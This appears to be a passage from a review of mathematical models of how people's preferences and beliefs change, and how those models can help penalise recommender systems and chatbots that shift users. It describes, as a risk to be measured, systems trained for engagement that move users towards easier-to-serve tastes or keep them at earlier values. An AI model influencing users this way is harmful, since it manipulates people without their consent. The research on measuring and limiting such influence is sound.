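# Models of how human preferences and beliefs change, and their use in measuring AI influence

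## What a penalty on induced change needs to predict

A model of preference or belief change predicts what a person will want or believe later from what they want or believe now and what they experience in between. Psychologists and economists built such models long before AI researchers used them, to explain things like habit, addiction and the effect of advertising. AI researchers have taken them up because software now picks much of what people read and watch. Recommender systems and chatbots can both leave users with tastes and opinions they did not have before. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, so training a system to maximise long-term engagement may reward it for moving users towards the easier ones.

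One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the system's score in proportion to how much it changes its users. The penalty has to compare a person's future with the system to their future without it, because people also change for other reasons, and a before-and-after measurement would include those changes. Each person lives through at most one of these futures, so a model has to predict the other.

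### Change without a system, influence without a change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much people's preferences change in ordinary life. It reports a survey of 160 people, repeated seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect, on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. For 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences changed by three points or more. If changes of one point or more are counted, the share is about 70%. Some of this is surely noise in the ratings, and because the figure excludes plans that fell through, there is no comparison group to show how much. The sample is also unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or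 AI training. Even so, this is a lot of change for two weeks, and it would have been easy to blame on an assistant that participants happened to be using at the time.

A measure of change can also miss influence that keeps a person's values from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a person's next set of values as the present set plus four terms: random exploration, a pull towards the people around them, learning from the environment, and a pull from a personal AI assistant. The assistant's term is α(M − V), where V is what the person values now, M is the assistant's running estimate of V, and α is the strength of the pull. M is an average over the past, so it lags behind V when someone is changing their mind, and the assistant pulls them back towards their earlier values. A before-and-after measurement would then show little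 change and suggest little influence, even though the assistant's influence is why the person changed so little. The model is theoretical, and the researchers chose the strengths rather than estimating them from people, but it is enough to show that the size of an observed change can understate influence as well as overstate it.

Influence therefore has to be defined relative to a baseline, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their baseline is an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. Under inaction, a person's way of evaluating things could still develop in many ways, some more likely than others. The system influences the person if it changes any of those probabilities.

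Medical statisticians face the same difficulty, since a patient either takes the drug or does not. They usually get round it with a randomised experiment, which compares the average outcomes of two groups. This also works for AI systems, but it measures the average effect rather than the effect on any one user, and it requires a system that people are already using. Training tries out a great many versions of a system, some too harmful to test on anyone, and calculating the penalty requires an estimate of each version's effect before anyone has observed either future.

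### The parts of the prediction

A penalty on induced change needs to predict a person's preference state and belief state. The preference state is the set of variables that describe what they want at a given time, and the belief state is the set of confidence levels they attach to various claims. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write these as θ and b, and stress that a system cannot observe either and has to infer both from what people do and say.

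A transition model gives the next state from the present one. In Kanwal and Tran's version, lightly relettered, it is a probability distribution:

(wₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | wₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here w is the state of the outside world, a is the system's action, and m is the way the interface presents that action. a and m are separate variables because the algorithm picks the action while designers set the presentation, and either may change a user's tastes.

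A choice model links the hidden state to something visible: it gives the probability of each choice from the person's present preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a standard form from economics, the logit model. A recommender shows a slate, meaning a list of items, and the user picks item x with probability

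P(x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β × value of x to the user)

The number β sets how consistently users pick what they value. Suppose two items are equally common in the slate and worth 0.5 and 0.3 to the user. The user picks the better one about 73% of the time when β = 5 and half the time when β = 0.

The policy is the system's rule for deciding what to show, say or do, usually based on everything it has shown so far and how the user responded. With these parts, a designer can run a simulation. The policy produces a slate, the choice model produces a click, the transition model moves the user to a new state, and the loop repeats. The designer then runs the simulation again with a comparison policy to get the baseline, which is how the user's state would change over time under that policy. The induced change is the difference between the user's states in the two runs.

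The right comparison policy is not obvious. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes three options in the context of robots that break things by accident. The simplest is to compare against the starting state, but this gives a system a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. The second is to compare against the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing since the beginning, and the third is to assume it did nothing only in place of its latest action. The last two differ considerably for a person who has talked to a chatbot daily for months. The second compares them with how they would be if none of the conversations had happened, while the third removes only the latest day's conversation.

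Other researchers pick comparisons closer to the application. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor.

"No system" is also ambiguous once everyone has an assistant, because it could mean taking the assistant away from one person or from everybody. In Tomašev and colleagues' equation, people drift towards the average of their neighbours. If the neighbours use the assistant, taking it away from one person leaves part of its influence in that person's baseline. Taking it away from everybody gives a different baseline and probably a different penalty.

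### The penalised objective

The usual formula takes what the system is meant to achieve and subtracts a weight times a distance:

J(π) = R(π) − λ · d(θ^π, θ⁰)

R(π) is the reward that policy π earns, θ^π is the predicted state of the user under that policy, θ⁰ is the baseline state, d is a measure of distance between them, and λ is how much reward the designer will give up to avoid a unit of induced change. The penalty's form comes from Krakovna and colleagues, who measured distance between states of a robot's surroundings rather than states of a user. For beliefs, b replaces θ.

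Suppose a user's interest in political news is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the system, it would drift to 0.30, perhaps because an election is coming. With the system, it rises to 0.50. The observed change is 0.30, but 0.10 of that would have happened anyway, so the induced change is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. A system that kept the same user's interest at 0.20 would produce no observed change but an induced change of 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10.

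Suppose this policy earns a reward of 0.60, while a gentler one earns 0.50 and leaves the user at 0.35, an induced change of 0.05. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.40 and 0.45, so the gentler policy scores higher. With λ = 0.25, they are 0.55 and about 0.49, so the pushier policy scores higher. The two tie at λ = 2/3. The formula does not determine which λ is right. The 0.30 that the user would have reached alone is the only number in the example that no record of this user can contain.

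The distance d can also be defined in different ways. In the recommender work, Carroll and colleagues measure it in units of engagement. They take the items the user chose under the policy, value them by the preferences the user has by then, and subtract their value under the preferences the user would have had at the baseline. If a feed has turned someone into a devotee of conspiracy videos, those videos score high on the new preferences and low on the baseline ones, so the distance is large. A new taste for things the person would have liked anyway adds almost nothing to the distance.

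If v is the value of the chosen items under the user's present preferences and v⁰ is their value under baseline preferences, subtracting a share ν of the gap gives v − ν(v − v⁰) = (1 − ν)v + νv⁰. The penalised system therefore maximises a weighted average of how much the user likes the items now and how much the baseline user would have liked them. The experiments gave equal weight to the user's present preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had after seeing random recommendations. The gap is used as a distance, but it is negative when the baseline user would have liked the chosen items more, and the penalty then becomes a bonus.

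### Preferences, beliefs and behaviour

A user's behaviour can change while their preferences stay the same, so a penalty on changes in behaviour is not a reliable substitute for one on changes in the hidden states, even though behaviour is easier to record. In the choice model, if a user values all items equally and political items make up 20% of the slate, 20% of the user's clicks go to politics. If the recommender raises the share of political items to 60%, the share of clicks that go to politics also rises to 60%, although the user's preferences have not changed.

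Behaviour also changes when beliefs change. Someone who reads that a restaurant has given people food poisoning stops asking for a table there, but still wants a good dinner and no illness. Deeper preferences can depend on beliefs too. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, students' preferences about how to be taught depended partly on mistaken folk theories of learning, and changed when someone corrected those theories. In their 2024 work, Carroll and colleagues combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state". This simplifies the mathematics, but a penalty on changes to that state would not distinguish a corrected belief from a changed preference. A designer who wants to treat the two differently has to model and measure beliefs and preferences separately.

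The direct way to measure preferences is to ask people. *HorizonBench* used ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to people who in 2023 had described in their own words how an AI model should behave. It showed 530 of them their old text, asked on a five-point scale whether it still represented their preferences, and let them edit it until it did. It then counted the single-character edits. That count is only a rough measure of how much someone has changed, since inserting "not" can reverse a preference with a few characters. Measuring beliefs requires a different question, such as how likely a person thinks it is that a given claim is true, asked in the same words before and after. Measuring behaviour requires only an interaction log, which records what the system showed and what the user did.

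All of these measurements are noisy. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six pairs twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. A logit choice model produces such flips even when preferences don't change, because someone who favours patient A with probability 0.9 will still pick patient B one time in ten.

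Noise does not seem to explain all of the change, though. When the researchers fitted a separate decision model to each session, the models for the same person were less alike the further apart the sessions were, which looks like real drift in at least some people. Separating drift from noise takes more than two answers from each person, with some questions repeated close together and some far apart. Even then, how a question is asked may affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran point to the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate.

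### Bounded influence

Kanwal and Tran also give one of the more recent formal statements of a limit on induced change, under the name "bounded influence". Theirs is a constraint and not a penalty, so no amount of reward can buy a way past it. At each time t they take the expected preference state under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀, and measure the distance between them:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

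A policy is admissible only if the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period stays within a budget B and Δ(t) never exceeds a limit δmax.

In the earlier example, the user goes from 0.20 to 0.50 with the system and would go from 0.20 to 0.30 without it. If both changes happen steadily over four weeks, the gap between the two futures is 0.05 after the first week, then 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. These gaps sum to 0.50, so a budget of 0.40 would rule out the policy. A lasting shift uses up budget every week, so a brief shift uses less of it than a permanent one of the same size, which seems sensible.

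Kanwal and Tran mean the limit per step to restrain the speed of change, but the formula caps the size of the gap. With δmax = 0.10, the policy fails in week three, although the gap never grows by more than 0.05 in a week. Capping the growth of the gap from one step to the next would restrain speed.

Comparing expected states can also miss influence. If a system is equally likely to push a person to 0.10 or to 0.90, and the person would otherwise have stayed at 0.50, the expected states are identical and Δ is zero. The 2024 definition from Carroll and colleagues compares whole distributions, so it would count this case as influence, but it would also count any other difference, however slight.

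Both terms in Δ(t) are forecasts, so the constraint requires a model that predicts how the user would change under both π and π₀. Kanwal and Tran do not supply one. They leave the baseline, the distance and the limits open, and write that preference evolution "must be learned rather than assumed".

### Where the models come from

Such a model can come from three places. One is theory, where someone writes equations for how exposure, habit or argument changes a person, and fits or guesses a few parameters. Carroll and colleagues note that earlier simulations of recommenders mostly relied on hand-written rules of this kind. Such models can simulate any policy, including one nobody has deployed, but their predictions are only as good as the assumed form of the equations.

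Interaction logs are another source. In the 2022 recommender work, a neural network learns how preferences seem to change from past slates and clicks. This approach doesn't assume a transition model, but it still assumes a choice model, and the network must predict responses to policies that the logs may not cover.

The third is the simulated user, a program, often a language model, that answers in place of a person. Li and colleagues combine simulated users with data from people. In their generator, each life event has a 15% chance of changing a user's preferences, a figure they chose to fit their human study. Language models then invent the event and the new preferences, and write six months of conversation to match. Researchers can produce thousands of such users and put the same one through both futures, which is impossible with a real person. Only experiments with people can show how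 closely the changes in simulated users match those in people.

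## Models of exposure, reward and adaptation

The simplest transition models are short, hand-written equations in which each piece of content moves a user's preferences by a fixed rule. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) contains one for each of three effects that psychologists had already studied. Mere exposure makes people like things more after seeing them often. Operant conditioning draws people towards whatever turned out better than they expected. Hedonic adaptation eventually returns their enjoyment to its usual level.

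In all three models, the preference state θ is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the content, such as how much sport it contains. Each item has a matching list, v, which never changes. A user's rating of an item is the sum of the products of matching entries in θ and v, plus noise. The examples below use a single feature, for which a θ of 1 means strong interest, 0 means indifference and −1 means strong dislike.

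### Mere exposure

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after repeated exposure to it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named the effect in a 1968 paper, which cited the case of someone who attended a course at Oregon State University in 1967 inside a black bag. The other students were hostile at first and friendly later. In Zajonc's own studies, liking rose most steeply over the first few exposures and then levelled off, according to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*.

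Much of the later research used material that means nothing to participants, such as Japanese characters for people who don't read Japanese. Curmei and colleagues therefore rely on studies of advertising and product design. In one, by Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented but plausible products in different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points.

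The update rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(vₜ − θₜ)

Here θₜ is the user's preference before the item, vₜ is the item, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the remaining distance that the preference moves at each exposure. For a user at 0.20 who is repeatedly shown content at 1, with γ = 0.1, the initial distance is 0.80, so the first exposure adds 0.08 and brings the preference to 0.28. The second adds 0.072. After n exposures the preference is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.72 after ten and 0.99 after forty. The shrinking steps match the shape that Zajonc found. The change does not depend on whether the user enjoyed the item or even opened it.

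In the simulations, the preference changed differently depending on the recommender's policy. A recommender that always showed the same item, or always the one with the highest predicted rating, moved the preference all the way to a single item. Random recommendations kept it fluctuating around the average of all available items. When the recommender showed highly rated items more often, but not always, the preference kept moving, and it stayed further from the average the more strongly the recommender favoured those items.

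Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reached a similar result by mathematical analysis. Their recommender treats users' tastes as fixed, but its recommendations change them. The more it relies on what it has already learned instead of trying other recommendations, the more it can polarise its users.

### When more exposure lowers liking

The mere-exposure rule only moves a preference towards the content, but in experiments liking often rises and then falls. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues, summarised in *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U overall. A popular explanation is that growing familiarity makes a thing more pleasant, while tedium builds up and eventually outweighs this effect. Montoya and colleagues doubted that this or any other existing theory fits all the data.

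*Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis, finds that attitudes towards an ad peak at about ten exposures in experiments, while recall of the ad is still improving at the eighth. In the worked example, the preference is at 0.72 after ten exposures and still rising, so for an ad the rule could predict an increase when the preference would actually fall.

The figure of ten does not always apply, though. *Headlines win elections*, which tested invented news about political candidates, notes that reversals occur for some kinds of material, especially from 30 showings on. The experimenters chose 40 showings, the number at which earlier meta-analyses had estimated the smallest effect, and exposure still changed how participants voted.

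Music streaming records show the same curve for some music. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports that the probability of listening to a new album rises and then falls with repeated exposure, while for classic rock it only falls, presumably because most listeners know it already. The result for new albums conflicts slightly with the meta-analysis, which found the inverted U for things people look at but not for sounds. However, streaming records show what people played, not how much they liked it, and listeners choose what to repeat.

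Under the mere-exposure rule, the users furthest from an item move the most, so someone who dislikes sport should warm to it faster than someone who is indifferent. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, tested something close to this by having people rate the same smells over several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant smells became more pleasant, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. The rule can explain the result for the very pleasant smells, which had little room to improve, but not for the unpleasant ones. If the same holds for media, the rule will overpredict change in people who dislike what a system shows them, who are probably the people a designer would worry about most.

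### Operant conditioning

B. F. Skinner's classic experiment on operant conditioning put a hungry rat in a box with a button. Pressing the button released food, failing to press it brought a small electric shock, and the rat pressed more and more often. The evidence about human tastes is thinner. Curmei and colleagues cite a simulated online shopping study in which experimenters varied terms such as price and delivery time between two shops, and a significant fraction of participants followed the better terms. A fixed preference for low prices would explain this as well as a change in preferences would. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that operant conditioning is a theory of behaviour and that applying it to preferences is an extra assumption.

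Their rule depends on surprise, the difference between how good an item was and how good the user has come to expect items to be:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ|sₜ|(sign(sₜ)·vₜ − θₜ), with sₜ = (2/π)·arctan(rₜ − r̄ₜ)

rₜ is the rating of the present item. r̄ₜ is an average of the user's earlier ratings in which older ones count for less, and sₜ squeezes the difference between them into the range from −1 to 1. After a good surprise, the preference moves towards the item. After a bad one, it moves towards the item's exact opposite, −v. (The formula as printed subtracts in the other order, which contradicts the accompanying text, and omits the factor 2/π that the stated range requires.)

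This rule produces cycles. Suppose the recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted rating. The user likes it more than expected, so the preference for it grows, and the recommender shows it again. Expectations catch up until the surprise is close to zero. A little noise can then turn the surprise negative, which lowers the preference. Because expectations fall more slowly than ratings, each further showing disappoints the user again, until the user has almost no preference left. Once expectations have faded, another item comes as a pleasant surprise and the cycle starts again.

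The crash is so steep because a bad surprise moves a high preference much more than a good surprise of the same size. With γ = 0.1, an item at 1 and a user at 0.90, a surprise of +0.2 raises the preference by only 0.002, because the user is already within 0.10 of the item. A surprise of −0.2 lowers it by 0.038, nineteen times as much, because the user now moves toward −1, which is 1.90 away. Curmei and colleagues found no report of such cycles in the psychological literature. They suggest that recommenders may be a kind of repeated stimulus that psychologists have not studied, or that the equation may be wrong. They propose weakening the response to bad surprises.

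Surprise may also act on beliefs first. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes an experiment with three music recommenders of differing accuracy, each of which gave a cue for whether the listener would like or dislike a song. The cues shifted people's ratings of songs they already had an opinion about, and a "dislike" cue lowered ratings more when they trusted the system. The researchers modelled what listeners expected after each cue with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, V ← V + α(r − V), in which the expected reward V moves by a share α of the gap between the actual reward r and the expectation. Here surprise updates an expectation about the recommender, which is part of the belief state, whereas the rule from Curmei and colleagues applies surprise directly to the preference.

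### Hedonic adaptation

The best-known study of hedonic adaptation, by Philip Brickman, compared lottery winners with people who had become paraplegic. According to Curmei and colleagues, it found that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness. The experiments they consider closest to recommendation are much smaller, and all use a 100-point scale. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. Ratings of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and ratings of pictures from an image search fell by between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six ten-second viewings, depending on the pictures' sentimental value.

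The rule is a steady drift home:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(θ* − θₜ)

θ* is a set point, the preference to which this person always returns. (Curmei and colleagues call it a baseline, but it is a fixed trait of the person and has nothing to do with a comparison policy.) With γ = 0.1, a user loses half of any departure from the set point in about seven steps, and with γ = 0.01 in about 69.

This equation does not include the content vₜ, which makes it a poor fit to its own evidence. Enjoyment of the songs and paintings fell while people were listening and looking, but the equation predicts the same drift for someone who never hears the song. It also predicts a rise for anyone who starts below the set point.

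When participants are asked for ratings could also explain why repetition raises liking in some studies and lowers it in others. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that mere-exposure studies usually show all the items before asking for ratings, whereas studies that find fatigue ask for judgements throughout. An AI system that asks for feedback after every item is closer to the design of the fatigue studies.

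*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) uses the idea of a set point to model people who notice their opinions drifting and cut down on recommended content, which lets them return to their original opinions. This encouraging result holds only if the set point stays fixed, but in economists' models of habit formation, past consumption has lasting effects on what a person wants.

### The same content, different forecasts

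Suppose a system shows content at 1 ten times in a row to a user whose preference is 0.20. With γ = 0.1 throughout, no noise, and the user's expectations held fixed for simplicity, the rules give these forecasts:

| Rule | Preference after ten showings |
|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.72 |
| Operant conditioning, user expects a rating of 0 | 0.32 |
| Operant conditioning, user expects a rating of 0.50 | −0.07 |
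| Hedonic adaptation, set point at 0.20 | 0.20 |

The forecasts differ even in the direction of change, so a penalty on induced change depends on which model the designer assumes. If the baseline is random recommendations and the average item is at 0.30, then under mere exposure the user would have drifted to about 0.27 anyway, and the induced change is about 0.46. Under hedonic adaptation, nothing the system shows has any effect, so the induced change is exactly zero for every possible policy, and a designer who assumed pure adaptation would never penalise anything.

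These effects can operate together. Curmei and colleagues simulated mere exposure at a rate of 0.1 with adaptation at 0.01. Under constant exposure, the preference of the user above would then level off at about 0.93 instead of 1, and it would return to 0.20 once the exposure stopped. With mere exposure alone, the preference would stay at 0.72 if the system stopped showing the content. The combination still cannot reproduce the inverted U, because under constant content the preference moves in only one direction, toward its end point. The operant rule can make liking rise and then fall, but the fall comes from disappointment rather than tedium. Interaction logs may not be enough to tell which of these rules is at work.

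### Building and criticising a rule

Curmei and colleagues intend their equations mainly to demonstrate a procedure. A modeller states a psychological effect, reviews the evidence for it, writes it as an equation, derives predictions by proof or simulation, and compares these with data from a real recommender. The modeller may then revise the equation. Curmei and colleagues did not compare their own models with such data, and they do not claim that the models would fit it well.

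Even people who agree on the psychology can write very different equations. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, start from the same three effects to work out when to show advertisements. In their model, lightly relettered, the value of the i-th ad, shown at time tᵢ, is

B(i) − c·Σ δ^(tᵢ − tⱼ), summed over all earlier ads j

B(i) combines mere exposure and hedonic adaptation into a benefit with diminishing returns. Annoyance replaces operant conditioning. Each earlier ad subtracts an amount that fades with time, at a speed set by δ, and c sets the overall strength of the annoyance. If δ = 0.9 per day, the third of three ads on consecutive days loses 1.71c, while the third of three ads ten days apart loses 0.47c. The rules from Curmei and colleagues count exposures and ignore the time between them. In the advertising model, timing matters a great deal, and the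 best schedule changes from evenly spaced ads to clusters at the beginning and end as annoyance lasts longer. Darmasubramanian and colleagues attribute a real-world value of 0.98 for δ to Curmei and colleagues, who estimated no parameters from data in their paper.

Simulation can at least rule out equations with absurd consequences. Curmei and colleagues criticise a 2019 model by Jiang and colleagues that resembles mere exposure but unrealistically lets interest in an item grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues concluded from this model that recommenders radicalise users. Curmei and colleagues also object to a 2021 model by Kalimeris and colleagues because the recommender's estimate of a preference acts directly on the preference, although a user can only respond to what the recommender shows. They add that audits of real platforms have not found the strong extremism that such models imply.

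Curmei and colleagues also criticise the recommender work of Carroll and colleagues, whose simulated users adopt whatever preferences they expect to bring them more engagement. That idea comes from an economic theory of chosen preferences, and they object that Carroll and colleagues did not discuss whether it applies to recommendation.

They prove that any mixture of their own three rules stays finite if the rates sum to at most 1, but this is a weak test. They also call it implausible for users to end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, yet this happens under their mere-exposure rule when the recommender always shows the top-rated item. The recommender's policy is partly responsible, since gentler recommenders avoid this outcome, but the rule also lacks any effect like boredom that would prevent it.

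A simulation by Curmei and colleagues shows how the assumed rule for preference change affects the evaluation of recommenders. For users with fixed tastes, a recommender that favours highly rated items by the softmax formula, the same exponential form as the logit choice model, gives the best possible trade-off between engagement and variety. The simulation compared it with a recommender that offers only items in the direction the user's estimated preference last moved. On mere-exposure users with γ = 0.1, this second recommender scored higher on both engagement and variety by moving users quickly from one taste to the next. A designer who looked only at the usual metrics would prefer it, while a penalty on induced change would at least capture these shifts in taste.

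### When the content changes along with the user

All of these models assume a fixed catalogue. A generative model can change what it makes in response to what people pick, and its developers may train the next version on those picks. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study this loop. In each round, the model generates a set of candidates and the user picks one by the logit rule, with consistency β. Developers retrain the model on a mixture of picks, with share η, and reference data such as real photographs, with share 1 − η. The user's preference then moves towards the average output of the new model:

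θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(v̄ₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

This is the mere-exposure rule with the average output v̄ in place of a single item.

If η = 1, meaning the model trains only on picks, small advantages compound. Suppose two kinds of image are equally common at first, and users value one 0.1 more than the other. With β = 5 and many candidates to choose from, each round multiplies the ratio of the preferred kind to the other by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten rounds the ratio is about 148 to 1, even if users' preferences have not changed. Wei and colleagues prove that any single item can be an end state, in which the model produces only that item and the user's preference matches it perfectly. They also prove that the system converges to such a state if it starts close enough to it. For classes as distinct as aeroplanes and cats, this means starting with one class at more than seven-eighths of the output.

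With enough reference data, every starting point leads to the same end state, so errors in the estimated starting preference fade over time. This matters for predicting induced change, because when the system can lock in to many different states, a small error can put the forecast or the baseline in the wrong one.

At β = 5, the proof's condition holds only if picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training set, with reference data making up the rest. In the experiments, far less reference data was enough. An image generator that initially produced ten classes about equally was retrained on the picks of a simulated user who preferred aeroplanes. With no real photographs in the training set, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and picks from a user who preferred cats shifted the output towards cats in the same way. When 90% of the training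 set was real photographs, the classes stayed close to equal for both users. When half was, the first user's share of aeroplanes settled at around 50%. The language model GPT-2, retrained on picks from a simulated user who liked sport, produced over 90% sports news by round ten.

These experiments had no human participants and hardly test the drift in preferences. Wei and colleagues set γ to 0.01, so after 20 rounds the simulated user's original preference still carried about 82% of the weight. Aeroplanes came to dominate the output mostly because the model was retrained on images selected by a nearly constant preference. When γ was raised to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly. The user's preference first moved towards the mixed output, which weakened the selection, and moved back towards aeroplanes only as they began to crowd out everything else.

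## Models of how beliefs respond to arguments and evidence

The rules for exposure, reward and adaptation do not depend on the meaning of the content. Someone who reads that a drug trial has failed changes their mind because of what they learned, and seeing an unrelated article ten times would not have the same effect. Predicting this kind of change requires a transition model for the belief state in which a message's effect depends on its argument and on what the reader already thinks. In the equations below, b is a person's confidence in a single claim, from 0 to 1.

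### Updating and averaging

Bayes' rule from probability theory describes how confidence should respond to evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone with a confidence of 0.30 in the claim has odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds to about 1.29, which is a confidence of 0.56.

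People may move less than this. Models often account for this by raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. If a person gives the evidence half weight, the ratio becomes the square root of 3, about 1.73, and their confidence rises only to 0.43. A single update can't show why someone moved so little, because a person who gives half weight to a ratio of 3 reaches the same confidence as one who gives full weight to a ratio of 1.73.

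Bayesian updating predicts that a change in belief lasts until new evidence arrives. It also implies that a system has no lasting effect if it only tells people something they would soon have read elsewhere. Repetition needs care. A chatbot that makes the same argument five times has given its user one piece of evidence, but a careless model would multiply the odds by 3 five times and predict a confidence of 0.99. The rule also needs a likelihood ratio for every message, as the reader sees it. (Some simulated users, covered later, link many claims in a network and pass Bayesian updates between them.)

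The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people average information instead:

b = (w₀b₀ + Σ wᵢsᵢ) / (w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

b₀ is the initial belief, sᵢ is the position that the i-th piece of information supports, and the w's are weights. Suppose someone at 0.80 reads a weak argument for the claim, one that supports a position of only 0.60. If the initial belief has three times the weight of the argument, the average falls to 0.75. For a Bayesian, evidence that would take an undecided person to 0.60 has a ratio of 1.5, and it raises 0.80 to 0.86. So if people average, a chatbot that pads a good case with feeble arguments will weaken it.

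### A lasting pull towards the initial opinion

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds an anchor to averaging. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) applies it to one user and a recommender. Relettered, the rule is

bₜ₊₁ = αb₀ + βbₜ + (1 − α − β)uₜ

where uₜ is the position of the recommended content, α is the weight of the initial opinion and β is the weight of the present one. Take α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for the content. A user who starts at 0.30 and only sees content at 1 moves to 0.44 after one item and levels off at 0.65. If the content then goes back to 0.30, the user loses 40% of the remaining shift at each step. This is the same equation as the mixture of mere exposure and hedonic adaptation that Curmei and colleagues simulated, with the initial opinion as the set point.

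The original model describes how opinions change in a group. In the version given in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020), each person has a susceptibility λ. They give weight λ to a weighted average of the group's present opinions and 1 − λ to their own initial opinion, so someone with λ = 0 never changes their mind and someone with λ = 1 keeps no attachment to their initial opinion. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), if everyone keeps at least some attachment to their initial opinion and influence can travel between any two members, each person's final opinion is a fixed weighted average of all the initial ones. Disagreement can therefore last forever in the model, as it often seems to in real groups.

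*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (2025) cites extensive empirical support for the model. But the model describes people discussing things with each other, and its success there doesn't establish that it fits someone reading a feed.

The right choice of anchor is also not obvious. Friedkin and Johnsen use the initial opinion, on the grounds that it reflects whatever influenced the group in the past. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) allows the anchor to differ from the initial opinion and to come from the media, for example. If an AI system can move the anchor, some changes that the model treats as temporary will be permanent. If someone has used a chatbot for a year, an "initial" opinion recorded today already includes the chatbot's influence over that year.

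### Biased assimilation

People tend to accept evidence that agrees with them and look for faults in evidence that does not. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues gave people with opposing views the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides came away more extreme. (The participants themselves reported how far they had moved, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of their answers before and after.)

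Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, turn this into an equation. A person with confidence b multiplies the support for a claim by bᵏ and the opposition to it by (1 − b)ᵏ, where k is the strength of the bias. If s is the average position of the person's sources, and the person gives no separate weight to their present opinion, the rule reduces to

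new odds = (old odds)ᵏ × s/(1 − s)

With k = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Sources at s = 0.75 then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and move a person from 0.30 to 0.56, as before. With k = 2 and the same sources, repeated exposure moves opinions above a threshold of 0.25 towards 1 and opinions below it towards 0, even though the sources favour the claim three to one. Someone at 0.30 first rises to 0.36, while someone at 0.20 first falls to 0.16. Giving weight to the present opinion slows these movements but does not change the threshold.

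The threshold makes induced change harder to forecast. If a survey measures a user's confidence as 0.27 when it is really 0.23, the forecast will get the direction of change wrong, and the error will grow with time. This problem doesn't arise when k is below 1, because everyone converges to the same confidence. With k = 0.5 and sources at 0.75, they converge to 0.90, which is still more extreme than the sources.

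Dandekar and colleagues define a network as polarising when the total of the squared differences of opinion between connected people grows. They prove that this total never grows when people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours' opinions, even if they mainly talk to others like themselves. In their simple model of a network with two groups that mainly talk among themselves, opinions polarise when the bias parameter k is 1 or more. The 2025 review *Opinion dynamics* also notes that biased assimilation promotes polarisation mainly in networks where like-minded people cluster together.

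Dandekar and colleagues also analyse three simplified recommenders. One always recommends the item most relevant to the user, and it polarises everyone. The other two randomly choose an item the user liked and recommend a similar one, which polarises only users who are already biased.

### Recommendations that leave preferences alone

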